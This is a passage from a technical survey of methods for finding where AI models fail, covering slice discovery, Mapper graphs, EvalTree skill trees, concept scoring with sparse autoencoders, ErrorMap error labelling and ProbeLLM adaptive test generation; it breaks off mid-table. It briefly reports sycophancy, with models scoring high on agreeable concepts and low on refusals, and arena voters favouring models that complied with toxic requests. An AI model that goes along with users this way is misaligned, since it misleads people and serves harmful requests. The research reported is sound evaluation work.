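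In a collection of celebrity photographs, Yu and colleagues' model correctly recognised 76.4% of blond people as blond, but only 33.8% in the slice that their method found. The images sampled from that slice all showed men. Spotlight found a slice with lower accuracy, 26.3%, but it was less compact, scoring 5.71 instead of 8.09. Accepting a slice with somewhat higher accuracy in exchange for compactness is reasonable if the aim is a group that an engineer can name. Yu and colleagues then added training images that matched the slices they had found. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random images raised it only to 42.4%.

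Because the method needs only a loss for each item, it also works on tasks without a fixed set of classes. For a model that locates pedestrians in driving scenes, it found a group of images taken at night on which the model's average precision, a standard detection score, was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall.

### Building a graph around the error

Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018), in *Fibres of Failure*, had used a graph earlier and in a different way. Their tool was Mapper, an algorithm from topological data analysis, which studies the shape of data, such as which parts connect and where they branch. Mapper turns a cloud of points into a graph:

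1. The user chooses one or more filters, each of which assigns a number to every item.
2. Mapper cuts the range of each filter into intervals that overlap slightly.
3. It collects the items in each interval and clusters them by distance. Each cluster becomes a node.
4. It links two nodes if they share an item.

Nodes can be linked because the intervals overlap. If a filter runs from 0 to 1 and the user asks for four intervals with a 20% overlap, the second interval covers 0.225 to 0.525 and the third covers 0.475 to 0.775. An item at 0.5 falls in both, so it can link a node from one interval to a node from the other.

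Carlsson and colleagues use prediction error as one of the filters, so items with very different errors fall into different intervals and can't end up in the same node. On the ten tenancy questions, with error as the only filter, all four failures would be in one interval. Clustering them by distance would give a pair about repairs and a pair about rent, whereas error-aware k-means put all four in one group. Two groups would be better if the errors had different causes, and one would be better if they all happened because the model can't count days.

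Their main experiment used a small neural network that read handwritten digits with 99.05% accuracy. When they flipped a quarter of the pixels at random, accuracy fell to about 40%. They built the graph from 9,472 of the network's internal values and used four filters: the probability the network gave to the true digit, the probability it gave to its own answer, the true digit, and the main direction of variation in the data. They then kept tightly connected groups of at least 15 images with below-normal accuracy, which left about 40 groups. They call these groups failure modes, although strictly a group is only a failure region until someone finds a common cause.

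For the digit 5, they did find some evidence of what caused the errors. The network misread three groups of noisy 5s, mostly as 8s. In some images, the noise had closed the loops of the 5, which activated parts of the network that respond to an 8. Parts that normally respond to a 5 were often inactive. In one of the groups, the network still gave the correct digit a fair probability, and in another it also tended towards 2 and 3.

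Carlsson and colleagues also used the groups to correct the network's answers. They trained simple classifiers to recognise new images that resembled a known group, then replaced the network's answer for those images with the group's true digit. Accuracy on 10,000 newly corrupted images rose from 41.14% to 60.47%. This probably overstates the benefit, because the images were new noisy versions of the same handwritten digits that had produced the groups. In cross-validation on a mix of clean and noisy images, accuracy rose by 6.4 points, which is equivalent to about 13 points on the noisy half.

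Mapper's weakness is that it requires many choices, and the filters, intervals, overlap and clustering rule can all change the graph. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) includes a stability test, which checks whether the graph stays much the same with a new sample of the data or a small change in the settings. If a group disappears when the overlap goes from 20% to 25%, it is a poor basis for retraining a model.

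### How well do the methods recover planted slices?

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weak groups, so researchers deliberately create one and check whether a method finds it. d'Eon and colleagues took 3,000 photographs in ten broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". They gave random labels to the 50 images in one subclass, such as a breed of dog, so that the model appeared to fail on them.

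Over 600 runs, Spotlight's F1 score was typically around 0.7. F1 combines the share of found items that belong to the planted group with the share of the planted group that the method found. An ordinary Gaussian mixture sometimes did as well but was often much worse. GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters each class separately, did worse still because the planted errors were spread over several labels. The test was fairly easy, though, because the model had probably already learned to tell such subclasses apart, and its embedding would then have kept the planted group together.

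Eyuboglu and colleagues planted slices in ways that resemble real causes of failure. In some settings they made a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class. In others they made the target correlate with something irrelevant, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains, or mislabeled up to 30% of a subclass. They then trained a new model in each setting and kept the settings in which the model underperformed on the planted slice. This left 1,235 settings, of which 984 used everyday photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity.

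Domino recovered the planted slice in 36% of the settings, and no earlier method did so in more than 23%. On photographs, Domino's top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

The choice of embedding mattered a lot. On photographs, CLIP beat the trained model's own internal values by nearly 15 points on the main score, precision-at-10, which is the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked items that belong to the planted slice. But CLIP did no better than a strong embedding trained on images alone. Its lead over the model's internal values was also much smaller when the model had learned an irrelevant cue, presumably because a model that relies on chest drains has to represent them. In that setting, Domino did worse on photographs than a simple baseline that sorted items by true label and prediction, without any embedding.

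The 36% could be too low or too high as a guide to practice. It could be too low because a trained model may have other weak groups that nobody planted, and finding one of those doesn't count. It could be too high because the evaluation compares each planted slice with the best match among all the groups the method returns, and a user wouldn't know which group that was. Precision-at-10 also ignores everything after the tenth item, so a method can score 100% without recovering most of a large slice.

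Yu and colleagues used 886 of these settings, all with photographs, and looked for the worst slice in each. They compared their method with Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot, which clusters a two-dimensional summary of the embeddings together with the model's confidence. The table gives precision-at-10:

| Method | Irrelevant cue | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
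| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

Their method also had the highest compactness scores, but that is weak evidence because it optimises compactness directly. The precision figures are better evidence because they come from labels the method didn't use. On average, though, only about 50–60% of its ten most confident choices were correct. It was the slowest of the four methods, but it took under three minutes for 16,811 images.

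Spotlight's low scores are in dispute. D'Eon and colleagues wrote that Domino's published comparison didn't match their experience, and suspected that the learning rate was too low. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran 1,000 optimisation steps per spotlight, the software's default, while d'Eon and colleagues had used 5,000 in their experiments. Neither paper shows how much this affected the scores.

### From image classifiers to language models

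Most of these results come from image classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, but the geometric approach also works on text without much difficulty. Yu and colleagues applied their method to a small language model that classifies online comments as toxic or not. The model recognised 61.2% of the toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice they found. Comments in that slice mostly took a positive attitude towards minority groups while insulting someone else, so the model had apparently learned to treat the positive attitude as a sign that a comment was harmless.

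These methods are harder to apply to language models that write free text. Domino needs a fixed set of labels and predictions, which a written answer doesn't have. Spotlight and manifold compactness need only a loss, so a grade from a rubric would work. But the choice of embedding is less obvious, because a language model produces a separate list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. When d'Eon and colleagues tried Spotlight on a question-answering model, they used the numbers for a single summary position and found little structure beyond broad topics such as civil disobedience.

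*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models, which avoids having to decide which text is "wrong". For each word in a large body of text, it joins a 768-number embedding of the word in its context to the probability that each model gave the word. The two probabilities would have almost no influence among 770 numbers, so the method scales them up to make 70% of the total magnitude. It then trains a sparse autoencoder instead of clustering. This network rewrites each list of numbers as a combination of a few features, and the method keeps the features on which the two models clearly differ. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect, and models trained for chat were better at some kinds of dialogue. Because the method looks for differences between models, it would miss a weakness that both share.

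*AIA²* (2026) combines several of the older ideas for text classifiers. It joins each text's embedding to the model's predicted probabilities, links nearest neighbours in a graph and divides the graph into communities. Using both embeddings and predictions means that texts in the same community tend to be similar in content and to get similar predictions from the model.

The most direct test on large language models, in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. The researchers used questions that already had topic labels, including 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require. They picked out the topics on which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong, hid the labels and used four methods to generate descriptions of the model's failures. A grader model then scored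 how well the descriptions matched the hidden topics, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

The basic form of IntegrAI, a clustering method, scored between 2.4 and 3.1. A score of 3 often meant the description left out something important. Mapper scored between 1.7 and 4.5. The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5 and beat Mapper in four of the six cases where both produced a result. Mapper's best score came from a set of mathematics questions in which every subject counted as a failure, so a method could do well there just by naming the subjects.

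This result doesn't show how well Fibres of Failure works, because Stringham and colleagues used the length of the embedding as Mapper's filter and considered errors only afterwards, when merging nodes. The models they examined, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old. But the result does show that a sophisticated geometric method needs to beat a plain request to a language model, and often doesn't. The scores measure only whether a method finds the known topics, so adding false ones doesn't lower a method's score.

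In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) have a person help group a model's errors. In their opening example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, possibly because it associated cold places with the north. A program could then propose a similar question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 wrongly answered "South", and a person could confirm that the two errors belong together. Each answer from the person helps the program choose the next question.

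One test of the idea used online comments and the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The program had to learn which comments belonged to groups that people had already defined. It found comments about women or Christians after a few hundred answers, probably because such comments share obvious words. It was much slower with comments that readers had marked as sad or disagreed with. Its best result for the "disagree" group was 85.8% accuracy after 250 answers out of a possible 12,504. That is less impressive if the group is small, because always answering "no" would also be right most of the time.

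There is less evidence so far that Mapper works on text. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) applies it to an offensive-language classifier, but on only one data set and mostly with simple filters. The paper recommends combining Mapper's graphs with statistical checks.

Other researchers have moved away from clustering embeddings. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which studies image generators, argues that such clusters often lack a clear theme because embeddings mix several properties. It describes a shift towards tagging each input with named attributes before grouping. *GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, has a language model propose kinds of failure and then tests them statistically against the errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) applies a mixture model much like Domino's to concepts that people have named, such as the attributes of an object, so each group already has a description.

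## How can results be broken down by skill, concept or type of error?

To break down a model's failures, an evaluator has to choose which properties to group them by. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem could be grouped by the skill the problem tests, the concepts active inside the model as it reads the problem, or the kind of mistake the model made. Three recent methods each use one of these approaches, and all three reuse existing benchmark results, so nobody has to write new questions.

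### By skill

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a benchmark's items into a tree of skills. The top holds every item, and each level below divides them into narrower skills, until each group contains a single item. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems in a branch about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% in a branch about using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

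Building the tree takes four steps:

1. A language model reads each item and describes the skill it requires, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. K-means divides the embeddings into groups, then divides each group again, and so on. At each split, the program tries every number of groups from two up to a set maximum. It keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own group than to the nearest other group.
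4. A language model names each group by summarising the descriptions beneath it, working from the bottom of the tree to the top.

Because of the first step, the distances are between skills rather than texts. "Counting days to a legal deadline" describes both a question about the deadline for returning a deposit and one about the last day to file a tax return, but the two share few words, and an ordinary embedding would probably put one with tenancy and the other with tax. The tree also depends only on the questions, so evaluators can build it once and use it for any number of models. In Domino, by contrast, the model's mistakes help to shape the groups.

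To find weak skills, the user picks a threshold $\tau$, such as 60% accuracy. The program works down from the top of the tree and runs a binomial test on each group. This test gives the probability of a result at least as bad as the model's if its true accuracy were exactly $\tau$. If a model gets 22 of 50 items right, that probability is 1.6%, so the group is significantly weak at the usual 5% level. If it gets only 4 of 10 right, its accuracy is lower, but the probability is 17%, so bad luck could easily explain the result.

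EvalTree reports a group only if the model is significantly weak on it and on every group directly beneath it that has enough items. The second condition prevents it from reporting too broad a skill. Suppose the tenants' advice service sets $\tau$ at 80%, and the model gets 70 of the 100 tenancy questions right, which is significantly below 80%. The model gets only 14 of the 40 questions that require counting days to a deadline right, but 56 of the other 60. The program then skips "tenancy law", goes down a level and reports "counting days to a deadline", provided the model is also weak on the groups beneath that.

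The same condition can also make the program miss a weakness. Suppose the 30 errors fall evenly across four subtopics of 25 questions each, so the model gets 17 or 18 right in each. The probability of a result that bad is 11% for 17 and 22% for 18, so none is significantly weak. The program would then leave out tenancy law as well, unless the user had told it to ignore groups as small as 25. Some of the many tests in a tree will also come out significant by luck. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this and leave it to the user to allow for it when choosing $\tau$.

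Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. In TextDiff, a language model reads a sample of items the evaluated model got wrong and a sample it got right, then suggests what might be causing the errors. QualEval makes a flat list of skills, for example 20, and assigns each item to some of them.

The EvalTree paper first tested whether models do badly on the skills that each method reports as weaknesses, using held-out items. On MATH and a set of real chatbot conversations, models consistently scored lowest on the weaknesses EvalTree identified. TextDiff, one of the methods compared with EvalTree, is a fairly strong rival because it resembles prompting a language model directly, which often beat Mapper in tests by Stringham and colleagues.

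This check doesn't show whether a list of weaknesses is complete, so Zeng and colleagues also planted ten weaknesses in made-up results for an imaginary model. They let each method report between one and 20 weaknesses and scored the overlap with the planted ones. For most list lengths, EvalTree's F1 score was higher than the best score either rival reached at any length. The planted weaknesses were all skills, though, so the test doesn't show how well EvalTree would find a weakness such as trouble with negation, which can affect every skill.

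EvalTree also tested whether its list of weaknesses helps a developer improve the model. A language model wrote two equally large sets of new training problems for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found on MATH and the other at general mathematical ability. Accuracy rose 2.5 times as much with the targeted set. Targeted data also gave the largest gain for a small coding model on a data science benchmark. That gain was slightly larger than the gain from training on questions taken directly from the benchmark, which should have had an advantage because they resemble the test.

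The training result is the best of the three pieces of evidence because accuracy after training doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. In the other two checks, a language model decided which items belonged to which weakness, so its mistakes could affect the scores. Both trained models are small and old by now, though, and a stronger model may have fewer weaknesses that extra practice can fix.

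A model can also look weak on a branch because of how answers are graded. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, EvalTree found a branch about inclusive and ethical communication in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below much weaker models. Zeng and colleagues read the items and found many toxic requests, on which voters had tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

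A long list of weaknesses also doesn't mean that a model is weak. Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on MATH for five small models and counted how many different weakness lists it produced as the threshold changed. It produced 71 lists for Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 42.7% of the problems, and only four for Gemma 2 2B, which solved 5.3%. A model that fails almost everywhere probably has few areas that stand out as worse than the rest.

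### By concept inside the model

EvalTree relies on a language model to label what each question tests. Competency Gaps, a method from Bohacek and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford, instead uses the concepts that are active inside a model.

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model stores most ideas as combinations of many numbers. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that BehaviorBox uses to compare two models, tries to undo this mixing. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

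$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

Here $h$ is the model's list of numbers and $z$ is a much longer list, with one number for each concept. The second equation uses $z$ to compute $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$. The functions $f$ and $g$ are simple, for example a rule that turns negative numbers into zero. The autoencoder learns $W$ and $b$ from a large body of text, while the language model stays fixed. Training aims to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ and to keep nearly all of $z$ at zero, so that only a few concepts are active at once.

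A toy case shows why the second aim matters. Suppose the model's list has two numbers and the autoencoder has three concepts. "Landlord" adds (1, 0) to the list, "deadline" adds (0, 1) and "refusal" adds (0.7, 0.7). The list (1.4, 1.4) could come from 1.4 units each of "landlord" and "deadline", or from 2 units of "refusal" alone. The second aim favors "refusal", because it uses one concept instead of two. Two numbers can represent three concepts in this way, as long as few of the concepts are active together. Bohacek and colleagues used a dictionary of about 65,000 concepts for Llama 3.1 8B.

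Nobody chooses these concepts in advance. A language model reads the passages where each concept is most active and writes a label for it, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

Competency Gaps then gives each concept a score, which is in essence an average of the item grades weighted by how active the concept is:

$$\text{score of concept } c = \frac{\sum_i a_i m_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

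where $a_i$ is the activation of the concept on item $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's grade on that item. Suppose a concept for deadlines has an activation of 0.8 on one question and 0.1 on two others, and the model gets the first question wrong and the other two right. The score is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1}{0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1} = 0.2$$

The plain mean of the three grades is 0.67, and the concept would have the same score if it were equally active on all three questions. Each question counts towards many concepts, in different amounts, whereas in EvalTree it belongs to only one group at each level.

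#### Weak concepts

Bohacek and colleagues first studied two models on ten benchmarks, then expanded the study to five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks for the machine learning conference ICML 2026. Llama 3.1 8B had some of its highest scores on concepts about looping through a sequence in code and promising to help the user. Some of its lowest were on politely rejecting a request, keeping professional boundaries, dates and durations, palindromes, and addition. Bohacek and colleagues connect the high scores for agreeable concepts and the low scores for refusals to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with the user.

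The concepts in Competency Gaps are much narrower than EvalTree's skills. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, EvalTree reported a weakness in applying Vieta's formulas and polynomial techniques. Competency Gaps gave the same model low scores on multi-digit numbers and boxed final answers, but high scores on mathematical notation and the word "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that the model has learned the style of mathematical reasoning better than the reasoning itself.

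The boxed answers and long numbers may simply be more common in harder problems. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't correct for difficulty.

Qwen3-4B had a low score on the concept "Foreign languages, names", so a follow-up experiment ran a new logic problem about two people ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80% of the time without names and 30% of the time with them. This is the right kind of test because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. But it used only one problem, with ten runs of each version, and had no version with English names. The drop could come from names of any kind, or partly from chance.

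Another check compares Competency Gaps with AutoDetect, an earlier tool that uses language models to write and grade questions, but this comparison can't show that any particular concept is a real weakness. AutoDetect divides mathematics, coding and instruction following into 116 categories and found weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B in 43 of them. Competency Gaps found weaknesses in 42 of those 43, but also in all of the other 73, so it would agree with almost any list of weaknesses. It flags so many categories because each one can match several concepts, and a single weak concept seems to be enough to flag the category.

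The scores are at least stable. When Bohacek and colleagues dropped a random fifth of the items, 100 times over, a concept's score typically moved by only about 0.01. They also analysed Llama's results with the concept dictionary of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and found similar themes. For example, Llama's dictionary has a weak concept for explaining time requirements, and Gemma's has a broader one for dates and number sequences. They take this similarity as a sign of robustness, and it means people can use the method on a model without its own dictionary. But it also weakens their argument for looking inside the model, because the scores may depend more on what is in the questions than on how Llama represents them.

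The labels need checking against the items they cover, too. Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, scored low on a concept labelled as image contrast adjustment, but the items under that label contained material such as Photoshop scripts and tutorials.

#### Missing concepts

The dictionary can also reveal gaps in a benchmark, because it includes concepts that no test question activates. Almost every benchmark in the main set missed at least 30% of Llama's concepts. A gap isn't necessarily a fault, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover recipes. A language model judged only about 10% of the concepts relevant to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

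A missing concept is a more useful finding when it belongs in the benchmark. MMLU, which tests knowledge in many subjects, includes history, but hardly any of its items activated both "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict". Bohacek and colleagues searched the benchmark by keyword and by hand, and confirmed that it has no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis. It also has none about the Arab Spring. In SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts, and none of the twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. These findings are stronger than most of the scores for weak concepts, because anyone can confirm them by reading the benchmark.

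Together, the benchmarks over-represented concepts related to authority, control and following instructions, and included few items on polite refusals or the model's own abilities and limits. Their average score therefore reflects obedience much more than refusal. Bohacek and colleagues suspect that this imbalance could cause weaknesses as well as hide them, because developers have little reason to work on what the tests leave out. The low scores on refusal are also less reliable, because they are based on fewer relevant items.

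### By type of error

Even if the 30 tenancy failures have three unrelated causes, a skill tree counts them all against tenancy law, and a breakdown by concept counts them against whatever concepts the questions activate. Separating the causes requires reading the model's answers. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the general list of error types built with it.

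For each wrong answer, an analyst model receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer must contain, then goes through the wrong answer point by point and quotes the relevant text. Finally, it identifies the first major error and gives it a short label in its own words. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose the first major error because later mistakes often follow from it. If a model misreads a rent of £850 as £580 and then uses the wrong figure in several sums, the analyst model should record the misreading.

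The labels are free text, so there can be thousands of different ones. A language model reads a batch of them and proposes categories, revises the categories as it reads more batches, and reviews the final list. It then assigns each label to one category. Repeating the process within a category produces subcategories. For example, "computation error" contains "formula misapplication error", which contains "spatial geometry error".

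For ErrorAtlas, the researchers took results from 83 models on 35 data sets, covering general reasoning, medicine, tables, code and the use of software tools. They sampled about 10% of the failures for each model on each data set, which came to 7,049 wrong answers. The process produced 17 categories, and the eight most common ones made up about three-quarters of the sample:

| Category | What the model did | Share of errors |
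|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | Left out something the task asked for | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstood what the task required | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | Drew a wrong inference | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | Mixed up objects, concepts or attributes | 9.0% |
| Computation error | Calculated or derived something wrongly | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | Broke a rule about format | 7.7% |
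| Irrelevant content | Added material off the topic | 7.1% |
| Factual error | Stated something false | 5.7% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the two largest categories of error, missing elements and misunderstood tasks. Together these account for 27% of the errors, nearly twice as many as faulty logic and false statements, which get far more attention. An answer with a missing element might, for example, address only part of a question or ignore one of the user's conditions. 82 of the 83 models gave answers with missing elements.

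Some of these failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. In one example, when asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o answered that Tasmar is a brand name for tolcapone and explained what the drug does. This counted as wrong because it left out the 13 inactive ingredients that the reference answer also lists, such as talc and red ferric oxide. A patient with an allergy would need that list, but many people who ask this question just want to know what the drug is.

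The share of each error type also depends heavily on which benchmarks are sampled. On three difficult benchmarks that test reasoning and expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), 35% of errors were logical and only 8% were missing elements. Even on these, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that about 44% of errors had little to do with weak reasoning. That figure includes computation errors, though calculating correctly is arguably part of what a mathematics benchmark should test. The models they name, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are no longer current, and newer ones may make a different mix of errors.

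#### How reliable are the labels?

The categories covered 95.2% of the sampled errors. A second language model checked whether the errors were in the right categories by choosing which label fit each error better, the assigned one or another picked at random. It chose the assigned label 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, a random alternative is often easy to rule out. For example, "inappropriate refusal" clearly doesn't describe a wrong sum. Choosing between "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning" would have been a harder test.

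The second model also judged whether the original analysis of each wrong answer was correct, and accepted about 91% of the analyses. This is a more direct check, but both models are language models and could make the same mistake.

Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran the analysis with three versions of the prompt and compared the labels for 100 wrong answers by hand. For 75% of the answers, the labels described the same problem in different words or at different levels of detail. For the other 25%, they described different errors, so the supposed cause depended on the wording of the prompt.

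The list of categories was more stable than the individual labels. A new list made with a reworded prompt and a 15% sample matched 88% of the original categories. One made with a smaller analyst model and a 5% sample matched only 52%, though it still included eight of the ten most common.

The only comparison of ErrorMap with human labels uses MMLU-Pro, which sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand. MMLU-Pro attributed 39% of them to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation and 4% to misunderstanding the question, with 10% falling outside these categories. ErrorMap gave a similar breakdown. This is encouraging, but the totals could match even if the labels for individual answers didn't. For example, both could classify 12% of the errors as calculation errors but choose different ones.

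Taken together, these checks support using ErrorMap to describe large numbers of errors. They don't support relying on its diagnosis of any one answer.

### One wrong answer under all three methods

One of the failures in ErrorAtlas comes from a problem that asks for all positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that

$$a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = 2001$$

The answer is 10, 10 and 1, in any of the three possible orders. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite worked out that no number could be larger than 12. It tried 12 and 11 as the largest number, then found the solution with 10. It wrote out the different orders in its working, but its final answer gave only (1, 10, 10), and the grader marked it wrong.

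EvalTree would put the problem under a skill, perhaps "solving equations in whole numbers by checking cases", inside a larger branch for number theory. The failure would lower the scores for that skill and every branch above it just as much as if the model had found no solution at all.

Competency Gaps would count the failure against every concept that the item activates, in proportion to each concept's activation. These concepts might include cubes, equations and the addition sign, which was one of Llama's weak concepts. The addition sign's score could therefore fall even though the model added correctly.

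ErrorMap labelled the error "Incomplete solution set", which belongs in the category of missing required elements. The analyst also correctly noted that the model had stopped its search early. With the numbers in descending order, the model skipped three combinations that begin with 10 and 9, 10 and 8, or 9 and 9. None of them leads to a solution, so skipping them left a flaw in the proof but didn't cause the wrong answer.

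An engineer who saw only the skill tree might add more number theory to the training data. The ErrorMap label suggests an easier fix, such as training or instructing the model to check that its final answer includes everything it found.

### What each method misses

A tree built from a benchmark can only contain skills that the benchmark tests. Since MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis, an MMLU tree can't have a branch for it, even if a model would answer such questions badly. The tree would also tend to miss a model's trouble with negation, because the description of a question's skill would probably leave out the word "not".

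Competency Gaps can reveal the missing Cuban questions, but only because the dictionary has concepts for Cuba and for military conflict. If a model has never learned about a legal doctrine, it may have no internal concept of it for the autoencoder to find. The method would then report no gap, even though the model would probably fail every question on the doctrine. Autoencoders are imperfect, so a dictionary could also lack a concept that the model has.

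ErrorMap needs answers that include some explanation, because an analyst can't tell why a model chose option C from the letter alone. Even with an explanation, the analyst may invent a cause. In one example from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, Stalin describes in a speech the "continual beatings" that Russia had suffered for being backward, and the question is which later decision in Soviet foreign policy this best supports. DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik, but the reference answer was the creation of the Warsaw Pact. According to the analyst, the model never mentioned the Warsaw Pact, which showed that it had missed the point about security. In fact, the model had discussed all ten options and had described the Warsaw Pact as a military alliance to counter NATO before rejecting it. The model may still have misread the passage, but part of the evidence for that diagnosis is false.

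ErrorMap also examines only wrong answers, so it measures each type's share of the errors but not how often the model makes that type of error. If 50 of a model's 100 errors are computation errors, it might have made them in 60 calculations, which would mean it can barely calculate, or in 5,000, which would mean it gets 99% of them right. An evaluator could get around part of this problem by using EvalTree to find a weak branch and its failure rate, then running ErrorMap on the wrong answers in that branch to look for a cause. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did something similar with the subjects in MMLU-Pro. They found that mathematics and physics had similar mixes of errors, but factual errors were more common in health than in history.

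## How are new tests generated to find failures a benchmark lacks?

All the methods so far work on existing inputs. If a benchmark leaves out a topic, as MMLU does with the Cuban Missile Crisis, someone has to write a new question to find out how a model handles it.

A language model can write new questions cheaply, but the model being tested will answer most of them correctly. If it fails 5% of the time, 100 questions written without a plan will produce about five failures, probably unrelated. Adaptive probing aims to find more by basing each new test on the results of earlier ones. If the model miscounts the days to a deadline, the program running the tests can try another deadline. The program must also determine when to stop. Fifty more deadline questions would show in detail where the model goes wrong on deadlines, but they might use up the budget before any test shows that it also misreads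 tax tables.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, a paper accepted at ICML 2026, treat this choice as the central problem. As an example of what a good search should achieve, they give the score

$$\sum_{k} \min(n_k, m)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of failures of kind $k$ and $m$ is a cap. With a cap of 5, twenty failures of a single kind are worth 5 points, while five failures of each of four kinds are worth 20. ProbeLLM, their tool, can't maximise this score directly, because it sorts the failures into kinds only at the end. It uses a simpler rule to decide where to look next.

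### Choosing where to test next

ProbeLLM starts by asking the target model (the model under test) questions from an existing benchmark until it has a preset number of failures. These become the starting points of two search trees, one for a mode called Macro, which moves to new topics, and one for a mode called Micro, which tests around a known failure. Each node is a question, stored with its reference answer, the target's answer and the grade. A new question becomes a child of the question it was generated from.

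For every node $v$, the program counts the tests it has made from that node or from nodes below it, $N(v)$, and how many of those were failures, $E(v)$. To choose among the children of a node $u$, it gives each child the score

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

and picks the highest. The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is larger for nodes that the program has rarely tried, and the exploration weight $\beta$ sets how much that counts.

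Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the parent has 12 visits. Node A has led to 6 failures in 10 visits, and node B to 1 failure in 2 visits:

$$\text{A: } 0.6 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 12}{10}} \approx 0.85 \qquad \text{B: } 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 12}{2}} \approx 1.06$$

The program tests B next, even though A has the higher failure rate, because B's rate is still uncertain after only two tests. If the target fails the new test, B's score rises to 1.13 and the program stays with B. If the target passes, B's score falls to 0.80 and the program switches to A. With an exploration weight below about 0.16, the program would have chosen A instead of B for this test.

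The program uses the same rule to choose between the broad and local modes and then to choose a branch at each level of the tree, until it reaches a question with room for another child. After each test, it updates the counts along the whole path. If local tests keep finding failures, the program makes a larger share of its tests local. But it always returns to the broad mode eventually, because the rule's second term for that mode grows while the mode goes unused. The procedure is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine further.

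### Writing questions with known answers

A second language model, the generator, writes the tests. In the broad mode, ProbeLLM groups all the questions so far by embedding, shows the generator the most central question from each group, and tells it to write about something else. New topics are therefore added during the search, whereas a grid-based search fixes its categories in advance. In the local mode, the generator keeps the topic and changes a detail. For the tenants' advice service, a local test might move the start of a notice period from 31 December to 30 November, and a broad one might cover subletting.

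If the generator gets the reference answer wrong, a correct answer from the target will look like a failure. ProbeLLM therefore lets the generator search the web and run Python code to write the question and work out the answer. If the code crashes, the generator can use the error message to retry up to three times before the program discards the question. GPT-5.2 compares the target's answer with the reference answer.

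Five annotators checked a sample of the results. They agreed with all of GPT-5.2's grades and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. The wrong references could make up more than 6.4% of the apparent failures, because tests with wrong references tend to be counted as failures. If a target fails 37% of its tests, wrong references could account for up to 17% of those failures (6.4/37).

### Turning failures into failure modes

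ProbeLLM uses GPT-5.2 to describe how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer, then embeds the question and description together as one text. Huang and colleagues call this a failure-aware embedding. Embedding the question alone would group failures by topic, regardless of their cause.

A toy version has four numbers, for tenancy, tax, arithmetic errors and outdated law:

| Failure | Question only | Question and error |
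|---|---|---|
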